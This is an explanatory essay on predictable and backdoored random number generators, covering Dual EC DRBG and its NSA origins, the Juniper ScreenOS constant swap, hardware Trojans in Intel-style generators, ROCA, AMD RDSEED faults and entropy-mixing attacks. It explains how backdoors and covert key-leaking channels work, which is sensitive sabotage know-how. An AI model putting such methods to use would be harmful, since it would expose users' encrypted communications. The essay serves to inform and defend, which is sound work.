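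The most recent discovery, from June 2026, was a programming error in the file transfer software CompleteFTP. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) explains that the software put 8 random bits into each 32-bit block of a number and left the rest as zeros. The security firm, working with Böck, recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA private keys. The fault was visible in a single RSA public key to anyone who knew to look for regular blocks of zeros, but the researchers found it by searching a huge collection for odd-looking keys. The developer had replaced the faulty RSA code in 2019. Fewer and fewer hosts ran the old version after that, but the share with weak keys levelled off, probably because customers updated the software and kept their keys.

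Comparing keys can also miss weak ones, as Heninger and colleagues pointed out in 2012. A device with an accurate clock and no other source of entropy makes a key that depends on when it first started. Linux measured that time in nanoseconds, so two devices would almost never make the same key. But an attacker who could work out the start time to within a second would have only a billion possibilities to try, or about 30 bits.

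## How can a generator be predictable only to its designer?

Most of the weak keys described so far were made by machines with too little entropy. But a generator can start from a perfectly random seed, keep its internal state secret, and still be predictable to one party. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which NIST recommended from 2006 to 2013. Its design includes two published constants, and anyone who knows a certain number linking them can use a short piece of output to calculate everything that follows. No one has publicly shown a way to do this without that number. Cryptographers call a hidden property like this a backdoor.

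### A small version with ordinary numbers

The trick doesn't depend on elliptic curves, the mathematics that gives Dual EC its name. It also works with whole numbers, if you divide every result by 101 and keep only the remainder. Take two public constants, Q = 2 and P = 8, and a secret state s. In each round, the generator calculates

output = Q^s mod 101

next state = P^s mod 101

Suppose the state is 7. The output is the remainder of 2^7 = 128, which is 27. The next state is the remainder of 8^7 = 2,097,152, which is 89.

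An outsider sees the 27 and wants the 89. One way to get it is to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 27. That is easy here, because there are only a hundred powers to try, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The designer has a shortcut. Since P = Q^3, the designer can simply cube the output:

27^3 = 19,683, which leaves 89

This works because (2^7)^3 is the same as (2^3)^7, or 8^7. From 89, the designer can calculate the next output, 83, and all later ones without learning that the state was 7. Anyone can see that 8 is the cube of 2, but with large enough constants only the person who chose them would know the exponent.

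### From one output to the next state

Dual EC does the same thing with points on an elliptic curve. These are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, again using remainders, but after division by a very large prime. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and adding s copies of a point Q gives a point written sQ. A computer can find sQ quickly even if s is 256 bits long, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover s from Q and sQ on a well-chosen curve of that size.

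The standard specifies two points, P and Q. Writing x(...) for the x-coordinate of a point, each round calculates

r = x(sQ)

next s = x(sP)

The generator discards the top 16 bits of r and outputs the other 240, which is 30 bytes.

Now suppose someone knows a number d with P = dQ. If they can reconstruct the point sQ from the output, they multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state.

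The only obstacle is the 16 discarded bits, which have 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. Only about half of these give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker can use either. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the next state, runs the generator forward and compares the result with the next few bytes of real output. Shumow and Ferguson describe tests of this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, in which 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. They suggested discarding about half of each block instead, which would have left about 2^128 possibilities.

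An attacker needs to see some of the generator's output, which secure web connections provide. The two computers exchange random values unencrypted, then often use the same generator to make their secret keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment in which they and several colleagues put their own P and Q, with a known d, into widely used cryptographic libraries. A cluster of 16 processors needed at most about two seconds to recover the state from a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. Another version revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, which left 32 bits to guess, and the search took up to 64 minutes.

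The 2006 version of Dual EC let a program mix additional input into the state before each request, and this fresh entropy often defeated the attack if the attacker saw no more than 30 bytes at a time. In March 2007, NIST added an extra update of the state at the end of each request. The official reason was to stop someone who stole the state from working out the number the generator had just produced. The change also let the attacker recover the state before the new input arrived, leaving only that input to guess. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected the earlier number completely.

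### Where did Q come from?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American communications, designed Dual EC and supplied the points. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, confirmed this in December 2013 in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*.

Nine years earlier, in October 2004, Kelsey had emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could have been generated in a standard way instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues note that the private key Johnson mentioned is the secret needed to use the backdoor. Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood at the time why the answer mattered.

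Others did understand the backdoor. In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that explained it, how law enforcement might use it and how to avoid it. The application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, and went almost unnoticed until 2013. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also raised the problem with the banking standards committee that was developing the generator alongside NIST. Kelsey recalled that the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already using them should be able to pass certification.

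NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But the standard advised against doing so, "to avoid using potentially weak points". Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* notes that products using other points could not get FIPS validation, a federal certification. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used the option.

In early 2006, academic cryptographers showed that Dual EC's output was also measurably biased, which is disqualifying for a cryptographic generator. The obvious fix was to discard many more bits from each block, which would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

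The backdoor became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They had chosen their own secret number, calculated a Q to match and recovered the generator's state in every experiment. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, and that they didn't know whether the designer had the secret number for the official Q. But Schneier (2007) wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness could "only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

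### The 2013 disclosures

Most cryptographers no longer considered Dual EC viable. It was slow and biased, and its designer might be able to read any traffic it was used to protect. Yet dozens of commercial products still included it, and it was the default in BSAFE.

On 5 September 2013, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, Ball, Borger and colleagues described a 2006 NIST standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, though they didn't name Dual EC. They wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The agency had also pushed the standard on an international body, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

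NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual EC but said, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". NIST (2014) removed the generator from its draft guidance in April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and published the final version in June 2015.

In a December 2013 Reuters report, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) wrote that RSA Security had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Two unnamed sources familiar with the contract provided the figure, which was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Several current and former employees said government officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance.

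RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgment after concerns arose in 2007. ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, later stressed that the company had worked with the NSA's defensive branch.

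RSA's written reply neither confirmed nor denied the $10 million. A commentary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, accepts that RSA probably didn't know about the flaw when it made the deal. But relying on NIST could explain only why RSA kept Dual EC as an option after 2007, because NIST had never told anyone to make it the default.

### Was the backdoor deliberate?

The documents and NIST's own account show that the NSA designed the generator, supplied the points and discouraged a more open way of choosing them. They also show that people involved in the standard knew about the possible backdoor before NIST published the standard. But nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d or used it to read anyone's messages. An honest designer could have made Q from a random private key and then deleted the key.

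Examining Q can't show whether anyone knows the matching d. Every possible Q has one, and a Q chosen maliciously can look exactly like one chosen at random.

Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He said other people were welcome to use their own parameters. This innocent explanation might account for the NSA wanting Dual EC in the standard, but it doesn't explain why Johnson couldn't discuss an openly generated Q, or why products with other points couldn't be certified. If Menn's sources were right, the NSA also paid to popularize a generator it supposedly expected nobody else to choose. George added that critics had never shown the attack working in real life with their own parameters, but Bernstein and colleagues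 had posted a paper doing so a month earlier.

In 2008, an NSA employee co-wrote Extended Random, a proposed addition to secure web connections. It would have made computers reveal more random bytes, reducing a typical attack on Dual EC from about 2^31 guesses to 2^15. According to the proposal, the Department of Defense wanted the extra bytes for "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal didn't define.

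A deliberate backdoor seems by far the most likely explanation, though the case for it is circumstantial and the evidence that the NSA exploited it is even weaker. But by 2007 users had reason to distrust the generator whatever its designers intended, because they knew that whoever made Q might be able to predict its output, and they couldn't rule this out.

Intent matters more for the people who write standards. Kelsey wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that participants had identified both the bias and the possible backdoor during development, but that their changes didn't adequately address either. NIST had relied on the NSA for elliptic-curve expertise it lacked, and had ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that NIST could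 still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

### Juniper's second generator

Juniper Networks, whose firewalls had produced the largest group of shared primes in the 2012 survey, also used Dual EC in its NetScreen devices. These devices protected virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry an organisation's encrypted traffic across the public internet. Juniper added Dual EC in version 6.2 of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, released in October 2008.

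The company appeared to have taken two precautions. It replaced the official Q with its own, and it used Dual EC only to seed an older generator, X9.31, whose output the rest of the system would use. The second precaution should have protected the system even from an attacker who knew d, because the known attack requires raw Dual EC output.

X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reconstructed the fault from the released software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. When a program asked for random bytes, ScreenOS set a counter to zero and called a routine to reseed X9.31. That routine ran Dual EC, put 32 bytes of its output in a temporary store and copied them into X9.31's seed and key. A loop was then supposed to replace the contents of the store with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until the counter reached 32. But the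 reseeding routine used the same counter and had already set it to 32, so the loop never ran and the program received the raw Dual EC bytes still in the store.

In version 6.1, the counter had been local to the generating routine, so no other routine could change it. Several experienced researchers suspected a fault in that routine but missed the bug until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, noticed the shared counter. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 was not running.

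Version 6.2 made the attack easier in other ways. ScreenOS had previously sent 20-byte nonces when setting up a VPN connection, which were too short to recover the state of Dual EC because that takes at least about 26 bytes. The new version sent 32-byte nonces, and the first 30 bytes came from a single point. It also prepared nonces in advance, so it usually generated a connection's public nonce before its secret key. An attacker who knew d could therefore often decrypt a connection after recording only that connection.

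Checkoway and colleagues tested this on a real device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew d, made three VPN connections with different settings, and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. In an older version of the connection protocol, some settings made the session key also depend on a password that both sides already had, and a strong password then kept the traffic safe.

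### The change of Q

By September 2012, someone had got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q. The small edit changed the constant and the expected answer in a built-in self-test, so the test still passed. From then on, official ScreenOS releases contained the intruder's Q.

When NIST advised against using Dual EC a year later, Juniper reassured its customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. Both statements were wrong, because the devices were shipping with the intruder's Q and ScreenOS had skipped the X9.31 step since 2008.

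On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" that could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections. It warned that there was no way to detect whether anyone had. Researchers who compared the software before and after the repair found that Juniper had simply restored its earlier Q. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered their results.

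Restoring Q returned the devices to their state before the intrusion, which may not have been safe. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later account by the same research team, notes that Juniper had never explained how it generated its own Q or why it had adopted Dual EC. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's engineers, not the intruder, made the 2008 changes. It remains unknown whether anyone could read the traffic between 2008 and 2012.

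A device with the intruder's new Q produced different, normal-looking keys each time, and no test of its output would have let an outsider distinguish it from a device with the old Q. Debian's broken generator, by contrast, produced duplicate keys, and comparing devices exposed the router failures. Tampered chips can be as hard to detect as the new Q, and so can backdoors planted through the randomness used to train AI models.

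### Nobody but us

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can exploit. Proponents argue that such a weakness lets the authorities read criminals' or foreign governments' messages while strong encryption still protects everyone else from attackers. In 1993 the US government openly proposed a similar system, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls and given the government a protected copy of each key.

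The mathematics of Dual EC supports part of the argument, because the best public attacks are infeasible without d. Nobody has published the d for the official Q, even though Snowden obtained documents about the NSA's secret decryption programme, apparently without being cleared for it. The NSA may have kept d secret for two decades, or it may never have retained it.

But the Juniper intruder didn't need to steal anyone's d. They replaced Q with a point of their own, which presumably gave them access and shut out anyone who knew the old d. To keep a NOBUS backdoor exclusive, its owner has to keep the number secret and also stop anyone from changing the public constant in any copy of any product. The NSA couldn't prevent that change in Juniper's source code, even though the US government used the devices.

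Someone who can edit a company's source code can do serious damage even without a NOBUS backdoor, as a defender of NOBUS could point out. A separate change to ScreenOS, in place by April 2013, let anyone with a secret password log in as an administrator. But making a sound system's traffic decryptable normally takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. ScreenOS already contained most of what was needed, so the intruder had only to change one constant and update its test, and the change survived for more than three years.

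Dual EC also shows how a design can technically follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still fail its users. The algorithm was public and its backdoor depended only on a secret number, but that number belonged to the designer. Customers couldn't replace it if it leaked, or even find out whether anyone had it.

### Constants that anyone can check

The committee could have avoided much of this by choosing Q in public. Certicom's patent application described one way to do it:

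1. Choose a string of text and publish it.
2. Run it through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can steer except by trial and error.
3. Use that number as the x-coordinate of Q. If the curve has no such point, alter the string in a prescribed way and try again.

Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives Q. The person who chose the string doesn't learn d, because finding it would mean solving the same problem that protects the generator from outsiders. P must also be generated this way, unless it is already fixed for some other reason, because a designer free to choose P could generate Q honestly, pick any d, and set P = dQ.

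Kelsey called this the "obvious choice" in hindsight. The committee didn't insist on it because the backdoor hadn't seemed like a real threat and at least one company had already built products with the original points.

A designer who tried many strings in order to publish only the most useful one would have almost no chance of finding a Q for Dual EC with a known d. If the designer prepared a trillion points with known values of d and then tried a trillion strings, the chance that any string would produce a point on the list would be about 1 in 10^53.

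The procedure is weaker when bad constants are more common. If one elliptic curve in a million has a flaw that only the designer knows about, a designer who tries a million strings has about a 63% chance of finding at least one flawed curve, and the string that produces it looks no more suspicious than any other. Requiring a natural-looking choice, such as the digits of π, gives limited protection because the designer can still choose the mathematical constant, the number of digits, the hash function and the way to convert the result. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give over a million combinations. In *Standardization for the black hat*, a talk framed as advice for saboteurs, Bernstein (2016) points to a white paper on manipulating curve standards.

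Generators built from ciphers or hash functions, like the other three in NIST's standard, don't need a pair of points like P and Q. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a generator shouldn't have a skeleton key at all, even one that its designer has thrown away. Even if Q is verifiable, d still exists, and a future method of calculating it would expose everyone who relied on the generator.

Someone also has to check that the constant in a product matches the one the public procedure produced. Juniper had not published how it generated its Q, so a customer who noticed the new value in 2012 couldn't have known whether the change came from an intrusion or an update.

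## Can a hardware random number generator be checked?

Researchers found the intruder's Q by comparing two versions of Juniper's software. Someone who buys a processor can't check its random number generator in a similar way, because they can't read the generator's source code or see the physical noise it starts from. The chip outputs only finished random numbers, which would look much the same if the noise had nearly failed or somebody had tampered with the circuit.

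### From thermal noise to a random number

Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, launched in 2012, contain a well-documented random number generator that programs use through the RDRAND instruction. Intel commissioned an outside review of the generator's design, *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012).

The numbers start in a small circuit with two stable states, 0 and 1. The circuit repeatedly returns to a point of balance between them, and thermal noise determines which state it settles into. After each bit, feedback makes the opposite result slightly more likely, which keeps the circuit close to balance. The circuit produces about three billion bits a second.

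These raw bits are unpredictable but uneven. In test chips, the measured shares of ones and zeros typically differed by about 12 percentage points, and in one chip by almost 25. A conditioning step therefore uses AES, a standard cipher, to compress the raw bits into a 256-bit seed. A pseudorandom generator, also built from AES, expands the seed into 128-bit outputs. It must take a new seed after 512 outputs, but normally does so much sooner.

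The chip tests itself whenever it starts. It first disconnects the noise circuit, feeds a fixed sequence through the later stages and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. Then it reconnects the noise circuit and examines 256 blocks of 256 raw bits. To pass, a block must contain between 110 and 164 ones and a plausible number of each of five other short patterns. About 1% of perfectly random blocks fail, so the chip tolerates some failures, but it keeps the generator off unless at least 129 blocks pass. Similar checks continue while the generator runs.

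Those 129 blocks contain 33,024 raw bits, and the chip mixes all of them into a 128-bit key. Even if each raw bit had only 0.004 bits of min-entropy, the total would be

33,024 × 0.004 ≈ 132 bits

which is enough to fill the key. Hamburg and colleagues estimated that every chip they had data for produced more than 0.5 bits per raw bit, and they called the design robust.

### Why the noise stays hidden

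On the processors it sells, Intel disables the connections that engineers use to read the raw noise. The conditioning step uses a fixed AES key that is the same in every chip and isn't secret, so anyone who saw the raw bits going into a seed could calculate it. A connection that could also write to the generator might let an attacker replace the noise with chosen values. Intel (2025) explains in its programmers' guide that the built-in self-tests avoid the need for conventional test connections, which could undermine the generator's security.

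Hiding the noise also leaves outsiders with very little to test. Hamburg and colleagues ran NIST's test suite on the finished numbers, which passed "as expected". That is almost no evidence about the noise, because encrypted output passes such tests regardless. To study the noise itself, the reviewers had to use data that Intel had collected from pre-production chips, because they had no Ivy Bridge processors and couldn't have read the raw bits from the ones on sale.

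The self-tests only partly make up for this, because they look for gross faults, such as a circuit stuck on one value. Hamburg and colleagues found that with an optional filter on, many blocks could pass even if the noise circuit was stuck at 1 for 96% of the time, and software couldn't have detected the fault either. The fault would probably have done little harm, since the remaining entropy was about a hundred times what the generator needed to start securely. Intel also left the filter off in the first chips.

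A readable noise source would make faults like this easier to catch. It wouldn't show whether the manufacturer was honest, because a rigged chip could send good noise to the test connection and use something else for the keys.

### Sabotage below the wiring

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a chip factory could rig a hardware random number generator almost invisibly. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Using the wrong type of dopant in part of a transistor can permanently fix its output. The wiring and the transistor's outline don't change, so photographing the chip layer by layer, the usual method of inspection, is unlikely to reveal the difference.

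The researchers applied this to a design derived from Intel's. Its pseudorandom generator calculates each output as

r = AES_K(c)

where the key K and the counter c are both 128 bits long and unknown to an attacker. The researchers fixed every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values that the saboteur would know. The output then has only 2^n possible values. With n = 32, the change affects 224 stored bits, and each needs alterations to only four of the 32 transistors in its storage cell. The saboteur can search the remaining possibilities as easily as the 32-bit seeds described earlier.

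The rigged generator still passed its self-test. That test reduces four outputs to a 32-bit checksum, so a wrong set of fixed values has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the expected result. The saboteur knows the test's input and can simulate different values until some of them pass. Passing the test is better for the saboteur than disabling it, because a self-test that never reported a manufacturing defect might look suspicious. Nicholas Weaver pointed out in a comment on Schneier's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013) that the trick would have failed if testers could read the whole output instead of a short checksum. They couldn't, because Intel had decided to keep conventional test connections away from the generator.

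At n = 32, the output also passed all of NIST's statistical tests. But a buyer who suspected this particular change could detect it by looking for repeats, as with the Debian keys. With only 2^32 possible outputs, a sample of about 77,000 (1.2 megabytes) has an even chance of containing two that match. A sound 128-bit generator would almost never repeat an output in a sample that small. The saboteur could make repeats rarer by choosing a larger n, but the search would then take longer. A different backdoor could avoid such repeats by encrypting a counter with a key that only its designer knows, and it would be as hard to detect from its output as the one in Dual EC.

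This was a research demonstration that didn't involve altering an Intel processor. The researchers said in their August 2013 slides that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan, meaning a malicious change to a chip, and that all known examples came from academia. That is only weak reassurance, because this kind of sabotage is meant to survive inspection. It would also be difficult to carry out, since the saboteur needs access to the manufacturing process and detailed knowledge of the design and its tests, which Becker and colleagues thought would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

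### Good noise, bad primes

The best-documented hardware failures since then have been accidents. One of the largest, made public in October 2017, affected security chips from the German company Infineon that were used in identity cards, login tokens and laptops. The flaw is called ROCA, after the title of the paper that described it, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* by Nemec, Sys and colleagues. It made many of the RSA keys from these chips breakable, although there was nothing wrong with the chips' random number generators.

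The fault lay in how Infineon's software turned random numbers into primes. Testing random candidates, as OpenSSL did, is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library, probably to save time, built every prime in the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes and only k and a are random. For a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has 37 bits and a has 62. The prime therefore has only 99 bits of entropy.

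The pattern is visible in the public key. M is always a multiple of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. Multiplying two numbers from this group of 12 gives a remainder in the same group, so the public modulus also leaves one of these 12 remainders. One in four ordinary moduli would also do so by chance. With the full M for 512-bit keys, the chance falls to about 1 in 2^154, and the test still takes only microseconds.

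To break a key, an attacker guesses part of the information about one prime and calculates the rest with a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith. Trying every possible a would take far too long, but the primes have so much structure that Nemec and colleagues could replace M with one of its divisors and still have enough information for the method to work. This left far fewer guesses. They estimated that breaking a key on rented computers would cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, and half as much on average. Longer keys weren't always safer, since a 1,280-bit key was harder to break than a 2,048-bit one.

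*Public disclosure*, from the CRoCS laboratory at Masaryk University, reported about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In a sample covering about 10% of Estonia's citizens, more than half of the keys on ordinary identity cards were vulnerable, as were all the keys on the cards Estonia issues to foreign "e-residents". About 24% of 41 laptop models contained a security chip that produced vulnerable keys.

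The researchers had told Infineon in February, eight months before the public announcement. By October, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and others had released updates. Users could also make an RSA key on another computer and copy it to the chip, or switch to elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw didn't affect. As with Debian, updating the software did not repair existing keys.

Some of the affected products had passed demanding security certifications. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification, and Nemec and colleagues never saw its source. They found the flaw, which a test of the random number generator would not have detected, by studying the statistics of many keys they had generated on the chips and exported.

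### Zeros marked as success

AMD's 2025 fault was in the generator itself. Its processors, like Intel's, have a second instruction, RDSEED, which supplies seeds for software generators. When no seed is ready, the processor returns zero and uses a one-bit flag to show that the request failed. Programs are supposed to check the flag and try again.

In October 2025, Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, reported to Linux developers that some of AMD's Zen 5 processors were returning zeros with the flag set to success. Price could reproduce the problem by keeping the processor busy with RDSEED requests while other tasks used about 90% of the memory. More than 10% of the supposedly successful results were then zero. A true 32-bit random number is zero about once in 4.3 billion tries. If one result in ten is zero, it has at most

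−log2(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits

of min-entropy instead of 32.

AMD (2025) confirmed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction were faulty and the 64-bit form was not. Its bulletin describes a failure wrongly classified as a success, but doesn't explain what in the chip caused it. AMD rated the problem high severity because a local attacker might influence the values. Until a fix arrived, software could use the 64-bit form, treat every zero as a failure, or hide the instruction from programs.

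AMD released a fix for its main server processors on 28 October. Fixes for other products followed between 10 November and 26 December, mostly as updates that computer manufacturers had to pass on to their customers. A contributor to FreeBSD, a free operating system, later pointed out that not all manufacturers had done so and that many users don't install such updates.

An earlier AMD chip had an even simpler fault. Its RDSEED instruction always returned the same value, a string of 32 ones, according to the Xen Project (2025), which makes software for running virtual machines.

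Both faults were easy to recognise once somebody looked at the output, but a similar fault in RDRAND might not have been. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number generator, replied to Price that RDRAND appeared unaffected, but asked how anyone could tell. RDRAND runs everything through a pseudorandom generator, so developers probably wouldn't notice if part of that generator's key were zeros.

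### Should an operating system rely on the chip alone?

Intel has long argued that software can use its generator directly, with no other source of randomness. David Johnston, an Intel engineer, defended this position in a 2012 comment quoted in *Randomness generation* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014). He argued that security software often lacks entropy, especially in virtual machines, and that a processor can supply it very quickly. He advised developers to "replace the whole shebang" and stop using pseudorandom generators in software.

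The weak keys on routers show why a hardware generator is attractive. A processor with a working one doesn't have to wait for keystrokes or disk activity when it first starts. Intel adds that software generators are exposed to attacks on the computer's memory, while its own runs in an isolated part of the chip. A program that uses RDRAND directly also avoids layers of software that could contain bugs. Intel's guide cites the Debian failure as an example of a problem its generator could fix, but it would have helped only programs that bypassed OpenSSL's broken pool.

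Many operating system developers were willing to use the chip but not to depend on it. Theodore Ts'o, who then maintained Linux's generator, wrote in September 2013 that he was "so glad" he had resisted pressure from Intel engineers to rely only on RDRAND. That month, FreeBSD's developers decided to stop passing numbers from Intel's and VIA's hardware generators straight to programs and to feed them into Yarrow, a software generator, because "we cannot trust them any more". The Register's headline, *FreeBSD abandoning hardware randomness* (2013), overstated the change, since the chips would still contribute to the result.

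Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had been less worried about deliberate sabotage. In a July 2012 email quoted by Mackall (2012), in *random*, he argued that Intel would get a "huge black eye" if its generator proved untrustworthy. He had also called RDRAND "public and testable", and Bernstein (2013), in *Trojan hardware RDRAND*, replied that the dopant study had shown this description to be wrong. Bernstein seems to have the better argument. The risk to its reputation gives Intel a good reason to avoid sabotage, but a much weaker one if nobody is likely to find out. That risk also doesn't deter a factory worker or a government agency with access to the production line.

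A harder objection is that a saboteur who can alter the processor doesn't need to rig its generator. The processor runs all the software, including any generator that developers write to replace RDRAND, and could in principle copy the keys from memory. Mixing in other sources can't make such a processor safe, but it forces the saboteur to do something more complicated than fixing a few hundred bits at constant values. It also protects against honest mistakes, which are much better documented than sabotage.

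With the AMD fault, for example, Donenfeld calculated that Linux would have taken 768 bits from RDSEED before supplying its first random number, even if it had used no other source. Losing 10% of them to the fault would still have left almost 700, well over twice what it needed. Programs that called RDSEED directly had no such margin. During the same discussion, the developer Thiago Macieira decided to remove direct use of the hardware instructions from some software (Macieira 2025, *x86/amd*).

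Hamburg and colleagues, the reviewers Intel hired, considered RDRAND's output good enough to use directly for keys. They still wrote that the "most prudent approach" was always to combine it with any other available sources, to avoid a single point of failure.

An operating system can use the chip's numbers without trusting them. *randomness +- entropy* (Ts'o, 2013) quotes a suggestion for doing this from John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who had worked on the Dual EC standard. Linux could mix in 128 new bits from RDRAND whenever a program asked for random data, but count them as zero bits of entropy. If the chip is sound, the output gains fresh randomness. If the chip is broken, Linux has still collected as much entropy from other sources as it would have without the chip. Only a malicious chip that could see the other inputs before choosing its own might weaken the output.

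## Can one dishonest source control a number made from many?

Operating systems usually combine their sources of randomness by hashing them together. If x and y are honest contributions and z comes from a suspect chip, the system calculates H(x, y, z), where H is the hash function. People usually believe this is at least as unpredictable as H(x, y), however bad z is. Bernstein, for example, wrote in September 2013 that there was "no harm" in adding another source.

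Five months later, Bernstein argued in *Entropy Attacks!* (2014), on the cr.yp.to blog, that the belief was wrong. It holds if the suspect source has no access to x and y, but a source that can read them first can choose a z to suit them.

### Sixteen tries for four bits

Suppose a malicious device wants the final number to start with four zeros. It picks a random value r, calculates H(x, y, r) and looks at the first four bits. If they aren't all zero, it tries another r. Once it finds one that works, it hands over that r as its contribution. Each try succeeds with probability 1/16, so the device needs 16 tries on average. Every further bit doubles the work:

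average tries to fix b bits = 2^b

Fixing eight bits takes 256 tries, and fixing 128 is out of reach.

The device never alters x or y, so checking them would reveal nothing. Hashing z before mixing it in or passing the result through another generator doesn't help, because the device can include those steps in its trial calculations. The output needn't look odd, because instead of zeros the device can aim for successive four-bit pieces of a cipher's output, using a key that only the attacker knows.

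A weaker mixing function would give the device much more control. Bernstein credits a 2006 paper by Thomas Biege with showing that a linear function, such as addition, lets a malicious source determine the whole result. Linux used a linear entropy pool until 2022. Donenfeld (2022), in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, reports that a laptop took a few seconds to calculate how someone who knew the pool's contents could set them all to zero. Linux now uses a cryptographic hash function.

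### What four bits are worth

For an ordinary encryption key, four bits hardly matter. A 256-bit key with four known bits still has 252 unknown ones.

DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, are far more fragile. As with the Debian bug, one known nonce gives away the private key. Knowing four bits of each nonce is also enough, given more signatures. For any guess at the private key, the attacker can work out which nonce each signature must have used. If the guess is wrong, that nonce matches the four known bits only one time in 16. The chance of a wrong guess matching across 64 signatures is about 1 in 16^64, or 2^256, so the signatures contain roughly enough information to identify a 256-bit key. Nobody could try every key, but well-known mathematical methods can find the right one quickly.

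EdDSA, a newer signature scheme that Bernstein helped design, uses randomness only once, to make the private key. It then calculates each nonce from secret key material and the message. A malicious source can still fix four bits of the private key, which leaves a sixteenth as many possible keys. But the best general attacks on elliptic-curve keys take about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so the attack becomes only four times faster, taking, for example, 2^126 steps instead of 2^128.

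Controlling a single bit can also be useful if the device can do it repeatedly. A spying device may be able to read a user's long-term key but have no direct way to send it out. Many secure connections, though, generate a new key pair and send the public key across the network. The device can choose the last bit of each public key by rejecting about half of the candidates, and use those bits to send an encrypted copy of the long-term key. A 256-bit key would take 256 connections, and the bits would look random to anyone who couldn't decrypt them.

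### Seed once, then calculate

Bernstein proposes collecting enough entropy for one secure 256-bit key, then stopping and calculating every later "random" number from that key. A malicious source then gets one chance to influence the system instead of a new chance with every addition. Engineers can also test the later steps against known answers. To show that one key is enough, Bernstein points out that people already trust a single key to encrypt many messages safely, and turning a key into a long stream of unpredictable numbers is no harder.

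Most systems do the opposite, as Rowan (2014) noted in *Discussion*, on an internet standards mailing list. They keep adding entropy so that the generator can recover if someone copies its internal state. On the same list, Brown (2014) gave the example of a device that changes hands, perhaps during manufacture or repair, after a previous holder has copied the state.

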